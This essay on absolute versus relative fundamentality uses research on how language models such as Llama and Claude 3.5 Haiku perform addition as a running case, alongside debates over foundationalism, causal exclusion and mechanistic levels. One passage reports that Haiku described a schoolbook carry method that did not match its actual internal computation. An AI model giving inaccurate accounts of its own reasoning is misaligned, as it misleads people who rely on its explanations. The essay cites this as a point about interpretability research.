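# Relative and absolute fundamentality in explaining complex systems, and the search for the base units of neural networks

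## Levels, mechanisms and the senses of "fundamental"

Scientists usually explain what a complex system does by describing its parts and how they work together. They explain the circulation of the blood in terms of the heart, valves and vessels, the heartbeat in terms of muscle cells, and muscle cells in terms of proteins. Philosophers disagree about where such a series has to end. Some hold that a full explanation ends only at things that depend on nothing else, others that it may end wherever it is sufficient for the inquiry. The idea of a lowest layer of reality goes back at least to the Greek atomists. In recent years the same disagreement has come up among people who study artificial neural networks, who have to choose the units in which to explain what a network does and do not agree on them.

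### One sum, five descriptions

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Llama 3.1 8B is an open model from Meta with about eight billion adjustable numbers. Given the text "36+59=", it will very probably continue with 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 98% right.

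One explanation for why the model outputs 95 is that it adds, and 36 plus 59 is 95. This is good enough for many purposes. It predicts the answer in 98% of cases, but doesn't help predict what the model outputs in the other 2%.

But there are many ways to add, so another answer describes the algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models they studied represent a number as a position on several circles at once, together with a position along a line. On a circle of period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T, with coordinates (cos 2πa/T, sin 2πa/T), so adding numbers amounts to adding angles. On a circle of period 10, for example, 36 sits at position 6 and 59 at position 9. Adding their angles gives position 5, the last digit of 95. A circle of period 100 covers the whole range, and the smaller circles help distinguish numbers that are close together on it. This procedure is called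 the Clock algorithm, and earlier researchers had found it in much smaller networks.

A description in terms of features identifies the properties that a network represents internally and uses in its computation, such as "the sum ends in 5". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same sum through a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a second network trained to imitate Haiku's neurons with units that are easier to interpret. One chain of features handled the rough size and led to "the sum is near 92". In another, which handled the last digits, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two chains gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding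 the tens. This didn't match the mechanism they had found, so asking a model how it reached an answer is not a substitute for examining its internal computation.

A neuron is a single unit in one layer of a network, and it outputs one number. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on another, and these intermediate numbers, which vary with the input, are the network's activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) located a key step of Llama's addition in 28 of the roughly 14,000 neurons in layer 18. The 28 fall into groups, one for each dial; two of them, for instance, deal with odd and even. Setting the outputs of all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%.

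The remaining level is the weights, also called parameters, which training sets and which stay the same whatever the input. Each neuron in layer 18 consists of three lists of 4,096 weights, which Feucht and colleagues write g, u and d. For incoming activations h, the neuron's output is s(g·h) × (u·h), where s is a fixed smooth function. The layer multiplies d by this output and adds the product to its result. The 28 neurons together have about 344,000 of the network's eight billion weights. A description of the whole network at this level is exact, so it yields 95 and every wrong answer the model gives, but nobody would learn from reading the weights that the model adds.

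All five kinds of description can be true of one sum at once, and each raises a question that leads to a lower level. We can explain how the network turns its dials by pointing to particular neurons, and how those neurons do it by pointing to particular weights. The weights in turn depend on the transistors of a chip, and the transistors depend on physics, which raises the question of where the explanation should stop.

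### Three senses of "fundamental", and three questions

People use "fundamental" in different senses. Something is absolutely fundamental if it depends on nothing more basic, regardless of who is asking or why. Something is relatively fundamental if a given field or inquiry treats it as basic, without explaining how it works. For example, an epidemiologist can model a contagion as a web of contacts between people without explaining each person's inner workings. (Philosophers of mechanism say an explanation "bottoms out" where it stops describing lower-level parts, and many of them hold that this point is relative to the field.) Calling one thing "more fundamental than" another means only that the second depends on the first. Tuomas Tahko's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fundamentality* (2018), is that the facts of biochemistry depend on those of elementary chemistry,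 which depend on those of particle physics.

One thing can be more fundamental than another without being absolutely or relatively fundamental. Suppose that matter divides without end and that a whole depends on its parts. Half a brick is then more fundamental than the brick, a quarter is more fundamental than the half, and so on. Nothing in the series is absolutely fundamental, because every piece depends on smaller pieces. A quarter of a brick is not relatively fundamental either, because quarter-bricks are not the basic things of any science. Some philosophers reject the assumption that a whole depends on its parts. They think that parts depend on the whole, and that the entire cosmos is the only fundamental thing.

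Metaphysicians usually use "relative fundamentality" for the comparison between two things, not for what a field takes for granted. Tahko also warns against confusing this comparison with "relativized" fundamentality, which means independence in one chosen respect, such as having no parts. Philosophers want this weaker notion because, on the strictest definition, a thing is absolutely independent only if it depends on nothing in any way, and Tahko judges this probably much too strong. A particle without parts might still depend on something else, for instance through the symmetry principles that tie physical quantities together. So when people talk of an absolute base, they often mean absolute only with respect to parts. Some philosophers instead define the fundamental things by completeness, as the smallest collection that determines everything else.

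A request for the fundamental level also tends to conflate three questions: whether reality, or the system at hand, has a lowest level, whether an explanation must reach it, and whether research should look for it. These concern how the world is built, what makes an explanation good, and where to direct effort, and an answer to one does not settle the others. A physicist can be certain that particles make up everything and still accept an explanation of the heartbeat that never mentions them. Someone who doubts that there is a lowest level may keep looking for lower ones because each step down has been useful so far. Someone who thinks that only the lowest level truly explains might still abandon the search because it would take too many resources.

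It is easy to move between these senses of "fundamental" without noticing. "Everything consists of particles, so the real explanation lies in particle physics" moves from a claim about what exists to a claim about explanation, and that step needs its own argument. Some definitions build the step in. Tahko notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fundamentality* that philosophers sometimes define a fundamental fact as one that no other fact explains. This makes the lowest level the end of explanation by definition, but it doesn't show that a good explanation has to go that far.

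### Mechanisms, parts and Marr's levels

Explanations in biology and neuroscience commonly describe a mechanism, meaning parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a behaviour. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes mechanisms from aggregates in *Levels* (2015). The mass of a sand pile is roughly the sum of the masses of its grains, and rearranging the grains does not change it. If the cells of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, were rearranged into a sculpture, it would weigh the same but no longer process information. Real systems often mix the two. Layer 18 of Llama adds up what its neurons contribute, but each neuron's contribution depends on a good deal of organised computation in earlier layers.

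Decomposing a system means dividing it into parts that one can study separately. Any division will do for some purposes, and Craver points out that one could cut his dog Spike into four slabs of roughly equal length. The slabs do not help explain anything the dog does. Something is part of a mechanism only if it contributes to the behaviour that the mechanism explains, so one has to name the behaviour before listing the parts. Camillo Golgi, who stained cells to see their shape, would have listed a cell's visible structures and organs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who explained the electrical signal in the squid's giant nerve fibre, would have listed membranes, ionic conductances and voltage gradients.

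Likewise, in the network, the 28 neurons are parts of the mechanism for adding. Most of the other neurons in the same layer are not, though they may well be parts of a mechanism for something else. Parthood is still an empirical matter, because once somebody has chosen the behaviour to explain, an experiment can show whether a given neuron contributes to it.

A level of description is a choice of parts and variables for describing a system's behaviour. Levels can follow the nesting of mechanisms, with parts below wholes, but they need not. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing any machine that processes information. The level of the task, which Marr called "computational", concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of the algorithm concerns how the machine represents its input and output and the steps it takes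 from one to the other. The level of implementation concerns how those steps are physically carried out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these levels to neural networks and place the weights, the matrix multiplications that use them and the hardware at the level of implementation.

Craver reads Marr's three levels as different descriptions of the same system, each of which realises the one above it. They are not related as parts to wholes, since an algorithm is not a piece of a task. The five descriptions of 36+59 therefore do not form a single order. Moving from weights to neurons to layers goes from part to whole, while moving from weights to the Clock algorithm to "it adds" redescribes the same process. Features fit awkwardly into either order, because they belong with representations, at the level of the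 algorithm, yet researchers also count them and wire them together as if they were components. So "more fundamental than" can mean different things in the two orders.

Knowing what a network represents does not determine which algorithm it uses. Llama represents the months on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 on its ordinary circular base-10 representations of numbers, then converting 14 into February, rather than by turning the circle of months six places. They checked this by copying activations from the prompt "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, which made the model answer February. They also copied activations in the other direction, from month questions the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of these trials the correct sum (here 30) was already present, so the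 mistake came in the conversion, which a task-level description would not reveal.

### A system whose lowest level is in plain view

Findings like these are the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the procedures trained networks follow. Kantamneni and Tegmark divide the field into work on features and work on circuits, and say that a true mechanistic explanation needs both. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a graph whose nodes are units such as neurons and whose edges represent causal influence. Features need not match neurons one to one, because under the superposition hypothesis a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Many researchers therefore train a second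 network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

The standard way to test a component is ablation, which means removing it or setting it to zero and seeing what changes. Zeroing can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often substitute the component's average activation. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this to Llama 3 8B in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and found that, in the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for the model to keep answering arithmetic prompts correctly.

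An ablation shows that a component makes a difference on the prompts tested. As *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out, this does not show that the behaviour resides only in that component. *Position* also rightly complains that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" mean different things in different papers. It calls any subspace of a network's internal representations a feature, and says further evidence is needed to show whether the feature means anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "feature" for the variables that matter in the computation, which researchers have to posit and then discover, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

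A trained network is unusual among complex systems because nobody has to discover its lowest formal level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers have complete access to every weight and operation. They can compute the output for any input, repeat an experiment perfectly, and change any number at any point in the calculation. A physicist in the same position would know all the particles and forces and could move each atom at will. Researchers still lack an understanding of the network because no person designed the procedure it follows. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs were right.

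So the question whether the system has a lowest level has an easy answer here. It does: the weights and the operations on them, which together with the input determine everything the network computes. (This is the bottom of the network as a mathematical object. The chip that runs it has further levels below, but a different chip could run the same network, and the arguments about neurons and features do not turn on the silicon.)

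It remains open whether an explanation must reach that level, and research on arithmetic suggests why. Two groups studied the same published weights of a model called GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the model runs the Clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that it has no single algorithm but a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) lists further rivals, including symbolic pattern matching. The first two accounts may be closer than they sound, since a neuron that responds to every tenth sum could be described as either a heuristic or part of a ten-position dial. But the two accounts suggest different behaviour on unfamiliar sums, and complete knowledge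 of the weights has not by itself settled which is better.

How detailed an explanation must be seems to depend on the question. Naganna and colleagues asked why Llama models sometimes solve a sum written in symbols but fail on the same sum in a word problem or a line of Python. They found a compact set of neurons that all three formats share. Copying the activations of those neurons from a successful run into a failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, so they could answer their question at the level of neurons. Feucht and colleagues asked how a neuron combines two numbers, so they had to examine its input weights. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number in through the weights g and the other through the weights u, apparently so that the multiplication can combine them.

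In physics, finding the lowest level would be a discovery, but a neural network's lowest level, its weights, is already known. Many interpretability researchers look instead for a base above the weights, a set of units into which the computation really divides and at which explanations could properly end. Lindsey and colleagues propose features as the basic units of computation, by analogy with cells in biology, but acknowledge that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy. There may be one such set of units, several equally good ones, or none, and the list of weights does not show which.

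## The case that explanation must end at an absolute base

Some philosophers think that explanations have to reach a system's lowest level, or at least that they get their force from it. Knowing what that level is, as researchers do with a neural network, isn't enough to show this. One argument for the view concerns what it takes for anything to exist, and another concerns what can be a cause. A theory of how scientists leave out detail supports a milder version of the view.

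### Borrowed existence

Metaphysical foundationalism is the view that something absolutely fundamental exists and everything else depends on it. Oberle (2022) calls it the consensus view in *Metaphysical Foundationalism*, though some philosophers now challenge it. Its main rival, metaphysical infinitism, allows chains of dependence that never end.

The best-known argument for foundationalism, which Jonathan Schaffer put forward in 2010, is about inheritance. If a brick exists in virtue of its molecules, philosophers say that the molecules "ground" the brick, and on Schaffer's view the brick inherits its reality from them. If the molecules depend on something else, they inherit their reality too. In an endless chain, every member would have to inherit its reality, and none would have any of its own to pass on. Being would be "infinitely deferred, never achieved". Since bricks do exist, the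 chain must end in something that does not inherit its reality. Ross Cameron applied the same idea to parts and wholes in 2008. If complex objects exist only because of the complex objects below them, and there is no bottom level, it is hard to see how any come to exist.

If each person in a line borrows a coat from the person behind, there is no coat to pass along unless somebody owned one, however long the line is.

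Some endless series, or regresses, are harmless, however. If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, and it is true that this is true, and so on forever. Each truth depends on the one before it, and they all depend on snow being white. A regress is harmful, or "vicious", when each item needs the next one in order to have some status, and nothing ever supplies that status. Schaffer accepts roughly this test, so the argument depends on whether existence passes along a chain the way a coat does.

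Several critics reject this argument. Karen Bennett, as Oberle reports, looked for a reading of "never achieved" that would make the argument work and found two: that only independent things are fully real, or that only independent things can give rise to anything. An infinitist has no reason to grant either. Ricki Bliss asks why having a property because of something else should be an inferior way of having it. Einar Bohn grants that a regress would be harmful if each step explained the previous item away, but finding out what grounds a brick does not show that there is no brick. Bohn also compares grounding to the ordering of the integers, in which every number has a smaller one and no smallest number is needed.

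Foundationalists have also had to work out what they are ruling out. Many of them borrowed well-foundedness from set theory. A relation of dependence is well-founded if every non-empty collection of things has at least one member that depends on no other member. This condition is too strict. Leuenberger (2023), in *Circular Paths and Infinite Descent*, considers a theory on which everything consists of points without size. Take the collection of all objects that have some volume. Each has a smaller one as a part, so no member is independent of the rest, and parthood is not well-founded. But the points are more fundamental than all these objects and determine them, which ought to satisfy a foundationalist.

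In *Well-Founding Grounding Grounding*, Rabin and Rabern (2016) distinguish three notions of well-foundedness that philosophers often conflate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a weaker definition of foundationalism, on which everything non-fundamental depends on fundamental things that fully account for it. A foundationalist in this sense can accept that a brick can be halved forever, provided that points, or something else fundamental, account for all the pieces. The dispute is only about chains of dependence with nothing fundamental beneath them.

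The case against those chains rests largely on intuition, as Cameron acknowledges. Tahko (2018), in *Fundamentality and Ontological Minimality*, reports that most people in his audiences around the world did not share the intuition. This evidence is anecdotal, but it matters because the argument has little other support. Some foundationalists have therefore retreated to a more modest claim. O'Conaill and Pearson (2023), in *Infinite Regresses, Ground Conditions, and Metaphysical Satisfaction*, argue that we currently lack reasons to believe that a world without foundations is possible, and so should not assume that it is. This shifts the burden of proof to those who think such a world is possible, but it does not show that there is a base.

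### Explaining each thing and explaining everything

Cameron's own fallback is an argument from unity. In an endless chain, the next thing down explains each dependent thing, but no one thing or collection of things explains them all. Cameron considers this a disadvantage because, other things being equal, it is better to explain many things in the same way than to explain each separately.

Cameron argues only that a single explanation would be preferable, and so avoids the well-known fallacy of inferring "there is a y that explains every x" from "for every x there is a y that explains x". That inference is invalid, just as everyone's having a mother does not imply that someone is the mother of everyone. But a preference for a single explanation can be outweighed. An infinitist can point out that with no bottom level, the workings of every thing have an explanation in terms of its parts,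 whereas a bottom level would leave some things unexplained.

Bliss thinks that foundationalists often change the question. They begin by asking why a particular dependent thing exists, which can always be explained by something earlier in the chain of dependence. They then object that the chain doesn't explain why there is a chain at all, which it was never meant to do. Bliss makes a similar charge against Kit Fine, who wrote that one naturally expects a truth to have a "completely satisfactory explanation", ending in truths that need none. If "completely satisfactory" just means ending in something fundamental, then the demand is circular.

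Still, it can be fair to ask what explains the whole chain. Leibniz imagined a geometry book that had always existed, each copy made from an earlier one. The previous copy explains the contents of any given copy, but it seems we can still ask why there have always been such books. One response is the Hume-Edwards principle, according to which explaining every member of a series explains the series. Alexander Pruss objected with the example of a cannonball fired at 11:58 that lands at noon. Its states after 11:59 have no first member, and each is explained by an earlier state in the same minute. The principle therefore implies that the last minute of flight explains itself, without the cannon. Maşuk Şimşek, in a collection edited by Rennick and Leuenberger (2023), *Non-Wellfoundedness*, replies that the example only cuts a chain off from its beginning. The states in that minute also depend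 on what happened before 11:59, so the series leaves out part of their explanation.

That reply does not help with Leibniz's books, because they have no beginning to cut off. Billon (2023), in *A Recipe for Non-Wellfounded but Complete Chains of Explanations*, points out that scribes who faithfully copy whatever they receive could just as well have been copying the Bible forever. Their copying therefore can't explain why the books are about geometry. This seems right, and it means that explaining each member of a series doesn't always explain the whole series.

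But Billon also describes endless chains that do explain the whole series. Suppose an infinite succession of people have adjusted a plastic stick, each moving its length halfway towards 100 centimetres, and the amount of plastic always keeps the stick between 50 and 150 centimetres. The stick must then be exactly 100 centimetres long, and must always have been. If it were 101 centimetres now, it would have been 102 one step earlier, then 104, 108, 116 and 132, and six steps back it would have been 164, which is impossible. In general, if the length now differs from 100 by d, then n steps earlier it differed by 2ⁿd, which eventually exceeds any bound unless d is zero. With only three adjusters, the stick could be 101 centimetres now, having started at 108, so the explanation is complete only because the chain has no beginning.

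But a foundationalist has a good answer. The rule that the adjusters follow, together with the limits on the stick, fixes its length. The earlier lengths contribute nothing, and Billon agrees that in a complete chain of this kind, the laws alone explain every item. Billon defines a complete chain as one that leaves nothing unexplained except the laws, so one could say that the laws are the base and the endless series depends on them. The example therefore refutes the claim that an explanation without a first item always leaves something out, but it doesn't show that explanation can leave nothing unexplained.

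Cameron has since raised a different worry, that in an endless chain each explanation succeeds only if the next one does, so none ever succeeds. Şimşek answers in the same collection that this conflates two senses of "explanation". One is the act of explaining, which takes time and which nobody could perform infinitely many times. The other is a body of facts about what accounts for what, and those facts can all hold even if nobody could recite them.

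Infinitists add that a finite chain also leaves something unexplained, namely its last item. Some foundationalists reply that certain things by their nature need no explanation. Even if that is so, they still have to show that the things at the base are of this kind.

### Whether science has found a bottom

Schaffer (2003), in *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, divides the scientific case for a bottom level into three claims: that physicists will complete the theory of the very small, that the finished theory will describe particles, and that those particles will have no parts. Schaffer finds no evidence for any of them.

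Predictions that physics is nearly finished have a poor record. Max Born expected in 1928 that it would be over in six months, and Stephen Hawking predicted in 1979 that it would be complete by the end of the century, with a theory that physicists have since abandoned. Physicists have also kept finding structure inside things they had thought basic, first atoms and later protons and neutrons. The final theory, if there is one, might describe fields that divide without end. Even a complete theory of particles would not settle whether the particles have parts. Blaise Pascal imagined that every bit of matter contains a miniature universe, whose matter contains smaller universes, without end. If the same laws held at every scale, one finite theory would cover all of them even though there was no lowest scale.

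Schaffer concludes that we should withhold belief about whether there is a bottom level, which seems fair. A few discoveries of deeper structure are weak evidence that there will always be more, but they are not evidence that we have reached the end. Schaffer also allows that a complete theory would support a weaker kind of base, a level whose facts determine everything else even if the things at that level have parts. Such a level would be as useful for prediction as one with nothing beneath it.

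Schaffer went on to argue that there must be a ground of being. This is consistent with his earlier position because he is one of the philosophers who take the whole cosmos to be fundamental, so its parts can get their being from the whole even if matter divides forever. Someone can therefore accept the inheritance argument without thinking that explanation ends at the smallest things.

### Causal exclusion

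Jaegwon Kim used a different argument, about causes, against the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Block (2003) sets out the argument in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* in order to attack it. Suppose that thirst (M) causes a decision to drink (M\*). The thirst "supervenes" on a brain state (P), which means roughly that the brain state guarantees the thirst. The decision likewise supervenes on a later brain state (P\*).

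If P\* occurs, the decision occurs too, whatever came before. So the thirst can cause the decision only by causing P\*. But P\* already has a sufficient physical cause, P. Kim concludes that P is the only cause and that the thirst has no causal role.

This reasoning does not seem specific to minds. The brain state supervenes on the state of the brain's molecules, which supervenes on the state of their atoms, and the same argument appears to apply at each step. If it does, only the lowest level causes anything, and an explanation that cites a higher-level cause cites something that caused nothing.

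Block rejects the assumption that a sufficient cause at one level excludes a sufficient cause at another. He argues that if there are causal laws at several levels, an event can have a sufficient cause at each, because causal work is not a fixed quantity divided among them. Kim had replied that if thirst were a second sufficient cause, it would still produce P\* in a world without P, and a physical event would then lack a physical cause. Block answers with the story of Cain and Abel. If they had eaten slightly different food for ten years, their bodies would have been made of different molecules, but Cain would still have strangled Abel to death. Without the actual molecular cause there would have been another, so no physical event need lack a physical cause.

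Much depends on what causation is. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, notes that the most prominent objection to Kim is that the argument leaves some notions of causation untouched. If a cause is simply something without which the effect would not have happened, thirst and brain state can both qualify. The argument is more persuasive if a cause has to produce its effect by some kind of push. (Others answer Kim with causal emergence, the claim that a higher-level description can have more causal power than the one below it.)

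Block's main objection is that causal powers would drain away. If the causal powers at each level really belong to the level below, and there is no lowest level, then nothing causes anything. Whether there is a lowest level is an open question in physics. The Nobel laureate Hans Dehmelt proposed an infinite series of layers inside the electron. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, since physicists haven't ruled this out, whether cancer ever causes death is an open question too. Nobody should accept that defence, so something in Kim's argument must be wrong. Block distinguishes this from ordinary scepticism. The idea that the world began five seconds ago would also undermine what we know about cancer, but no scientist is investigating it.

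This objection is strong whether or not physics has a bottom level. Even if it does, it is hard to believe that hearts, viruses and molecules never cause anything.

Kim responded to Block in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003) with two main ways to stop causal drainage. The first is to deny that the argument moves down from wholes to parts. Thirst and the brain state that realises it are properties of the same person, whereas the properties of a single molecule belong to the molecule. A table can weigh ten kilograms though none of its parts does, and it can have effects because of that weight. The second is to say that any higher-level property that has effects is identical to the physical property that realises it, so there is only one cause.

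Both replies are reasonable, but they make the argument much less useful to someone who wants explanations to end at an absolute base. If the argument does not move from wholes to parts, it gives no reason to prefer particles to brains. If higher-level properties are identical to physical ones, then an explanation that cites thirst has already cited the real cause. Kim can use the argument against a particular view of the mind, or he can apply it all the way down and face the objection that causal powers drain away.

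### Starting from the base and removing detail

Michael Strevens gives the base a different role in *Depth* (2008). He holds that facts about causal influence belong to fundamental physics, but that there is far too much causal influence for an explanation to include it all, so an explanation should contain only what made a difference. For example, the gravity of Mars acted on Rasputin during his murder, but it doesn't help explain his death.

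To find the difference-makers, Strevens starts with a causal model of the event, a set of true statements about conditions and laws that together entail that the event happened. The entailment must follow the actual causal process. He then removes every statement the model doesn't need to entail the event, and makes the remaining ones as unspecific as possible without losing the entailment. Suppose that a ball breaks a window. A full physical model gives the position of every molecule and the pull of every planet. Strevens's procedure removes the planets and the exact positions, and replaces the ball's exact mass with a range of masses. The explanation that remains, on Strevens's account, is that something hard, heavy and fast enough hit a brittle pane.

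This must have a limit, because one could always weaken a model by adding alternatives. "Either a ball hit the window or an explosion shattered it" still entails broken glass, given suitable details, but it is a worse explanation. Strevens therefore requires the model to be "cohesive", meaning that the different ways it could be true must involve similar causal processes at the fundamental level.

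The resulting explanations can be very abstract. Imagine a wheel with equal red and black sections that people spin fast many times. It stops on red about half the time because a tiny change in speed is enough to change the colour, so almost any mixture of speeds gives about half. A record of the molecules in each spin would explain this less well, because it would include things that made no difference. So for Strevens a high-level explanation keeps its value even when the physics is available. Its explanatory force still depends on the base, which supplies the causal influence and the standard of cohesion. If biologists use a law without knowing what underlies it, Strevens treats the law as a black box, which is acceptable within their field but leaves the explanation incomplete by an absolute standard.

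Applied to the language model that adds 36 and 59, this account would start with all of the weights and discard or blur whatever is not needed to entail the answer 95. The result might mention dials or heuristics and no individual weight at all. (This is not the same as ablation, which changes the network. Strevens removes statements from a description and leaves the system alone.)

Strevens's procedure is weakest at its starting point, because it removes detail from a fundamental causal story, and there is no such story if matter has no lowest level. One could start at any level low enough to entail the event, since the procedure discards most of the detail anyway, but that level would be basic only relative to the inquiry. Scientists also rarely work in this order. They usually find difference-makers by experimenting at their own level, and James Woodward argues that lower-level detail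 can become irrelevant once the higher-level variables are fixed. Strevens can reply that the theory concerns what makes an explanation correct, not how people discover it. That distinction is fair, but the claim about the base still rests on the view that all causal influence is ultimately physical, which someone who takes causation to be a kind of dependence can reject.

### What would follow for ordinary explanations

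Even if all of these arguments worked, the inheritance argument would establish only that something exists without depending on anything else. It would not follow that an explanation of the heartbeat must trace the heart's existence back that far. The demand for completely satisfactory explanations comes closer to showing this, because it would make an explanation that stops at muscle cells incomplete. But that explanation could still be true and answer a doctor's question.

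An unrestricted exclusion argument would require every causal explanation to cite causes at the lowest level. But if higher-level properties are identical to physical ones, an explanation can cite those causes in the vocabulary of psychology or biology, without describing any particles. For Strevens, mentioning the base is often a mistake, because most of what happens there makes no difference to the event being explained. So none of the three requires every explanation to mention the base, though Strevens's account does require that a correct explanation be derivable from it in principle.

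## The case that explanation ends where a field stops

Biologists rarely derive anything from fundamental physics, yet their explanations are among the best in science. Perhaps an explanation can stop once it reaches what researchers in the field already treat as basic. But this stopping point needs some justification, because otherwise "basic for the field" might only mean that researchers are used to stopping there.

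### Where neurobiologists stop

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) contains the best-known statement of this view, that "bottoming out is relative". In their account, a description of nested mechanisms ends with components that a given scientist, research group or field accepts as relatively fundamental or unproblematic.

One of their examples is how a nerve cell depolarises, meaning that its inside becomes less negative. At rest, the inside is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Proteins in the cell's membrane, called channels, can let sodium ions through. Each channel has a corkscrew-shaped section carrying evenly spaced positive charges. When a change in voltage spreads along the cell, it repels these charges, and the corkscrew turns and opens a pore. The protein bends, moving a hairpin-shaped section into the pore, and the charges on the hairpin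 make the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions then flow in by diffusion and electrical attraction until the inside is positive by as much as 50 millivolts.

The explanation stops there. It relies on turning, bending, repelling and diffusing without explaining how any of these work. Molecular biologists and neurobiologists seldom go on to ask for the quantum mechanics of a chemical bond. Machamer and colleagues say this is because lower-level detail would be irrelevant to these researchers' interests, their training concentrates on certain levels, and anomalies rarely force them to look lower, although some problem might. Neurobiologists who study the behaviour of whole organisms stop at a much higher level.

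Stopping in this sense is different from running out of knowledge. Machamer and colleagues call a description a "sketch" if it has gaps that nobody can yet fill, and those gaps show where more work is needed.

Stopping points also change over time. In the seventeenth century, mechanical philosophers explained things in terms of pushing, colliding and fitting together, and later scientists added chemical, electrical and energetic activities. Explanations of the older kind can still mislead people. In 1954 James Watson, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, proposed that amino acids line up in the right order to form a protein by falling into holes of matching shapes in RNA. This explanation used only activities that biologists already accepted, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and this RNA is very similar even in species whose DNA differs greatly, so holes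 in it could not account for their different proteins. The real mechanism orders amino acids by hydrogen bonds between matching bases. An explanation can end where a field stops and still be false. Machamer and colleagues accept this, since they hold that ending in accepted activities makes an explanation intelligible but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

### Levels without a single ladder

If fields stop their explanations at different points, one might picture the fields as levels of a single hierarchy. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed something like this in 1958, with six levels running from elementary particles through atoms, molecules, cells and organisms to societies.

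Craver rejects a single ladder of levels. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) say that one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. For example, the retina is a component in the mechanism by which the eye turns light into nerve signals. The retina's components include rod cells, which in turn contain rhodopsin, a protein that absorbs light. Each step down stays inside the same mechanism, so there is no answer to whether rhodopsin is higher or lower than some molecule in the liver. Likewise, Povich and Craver say in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher or lower level than horses. Size doesn't determine level either, since a virus is much smaller than the elephant it infects but is not one of the elephant's working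 parts.

Even within one system, levels can depend on which behaviour we are explaining. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* illustrates this with ephaptic coupling, in which the electromagnetic field of a group of neurons affects the firing of another neuron. When two neurons communicate across a synapse, they interact as parts on the same level. If one of them also helps generate a field that affects the other, the field is on the same level as the affected neuron, and the neurons generating it are one level down. The two cells are therefore on the same level when we explain their synaptic communication, but on different levels when we explain the ephaptic coupling.

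The paper concludes that anyone who thinks a part's function depends on the investigator's perspective, as Craver does, must say the same about its level. This seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because the cells and their interactions are equally real under both descriptions and only their ranking changes.

### A relative stop and an absolute bottom

If levels are local, there may or may not be a lowest one. Povich and Craver think the levels could also descend endlessly, but that quantum mechanics seems to favour a lowest level. They cite an argument by Meinard Kuhlmann and Stuart Glennan that every ordinary, "classical" phenomenon has a lowest level at which the usual kind of mechanistic explanation works. Below it, things may have no definite location, and the properties of the parts may not determine those of the whole, so it is unclear what a mechanism would be. This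 lowest level differs between phenomena because quantum behaviour becomes classical through a local process. It limits this kind of explanation, but there may be further physical structure below it.

Glennan had earlier proposed an endpoint that is the same for everyone. According to Machamer and colleagues, he held that a lower-level mechanism accounts for each causal law, until explanation reaches the fundamental laws of physics, which are not causal and have no mechanism beneath them.

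This is compatible with a relative stopping point. Glennan's claim is about how far down mechanisms go, whereas "bottoming out is relative" is about how far down researchers go when they explain something. Craver and Bechtel state both on the same page, writing that decomposition continues until it reaches items that cannot be decomposed, and adding in a footnote that in practice an inquiry ends at parts that investigators find unproblematic or lack the tools to take apart. They say most decompositions go down only a few levels. If physicists proved that electrons have no parts, or infinitely many, neurobiologists would not need to change their account of the sodium channel.

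Still, compatibility doesn't show that stopping early is justified. Someone who thinks explanations keep improving down to the most fundamental level can agree that researchers stop sooner, and attribute this to limited time and computing power. A defender of early stopping needs a reason why the missing detail would not have improved the explanation.

### What the question asks for

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen found one such reason in the question itself. He argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question asks why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives, which people often leave unstated. The context determines both the alternatives and what kind of answer is relevant. If someone asks why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 to 36+59 rather than 94, the features for the last digit are relevant, but if they ask why it answered 95 rather than 85, the features for the rough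 size of the sum matter more. A good answer to one of these questions can be a poor answer to the other, even though both are about the same output.

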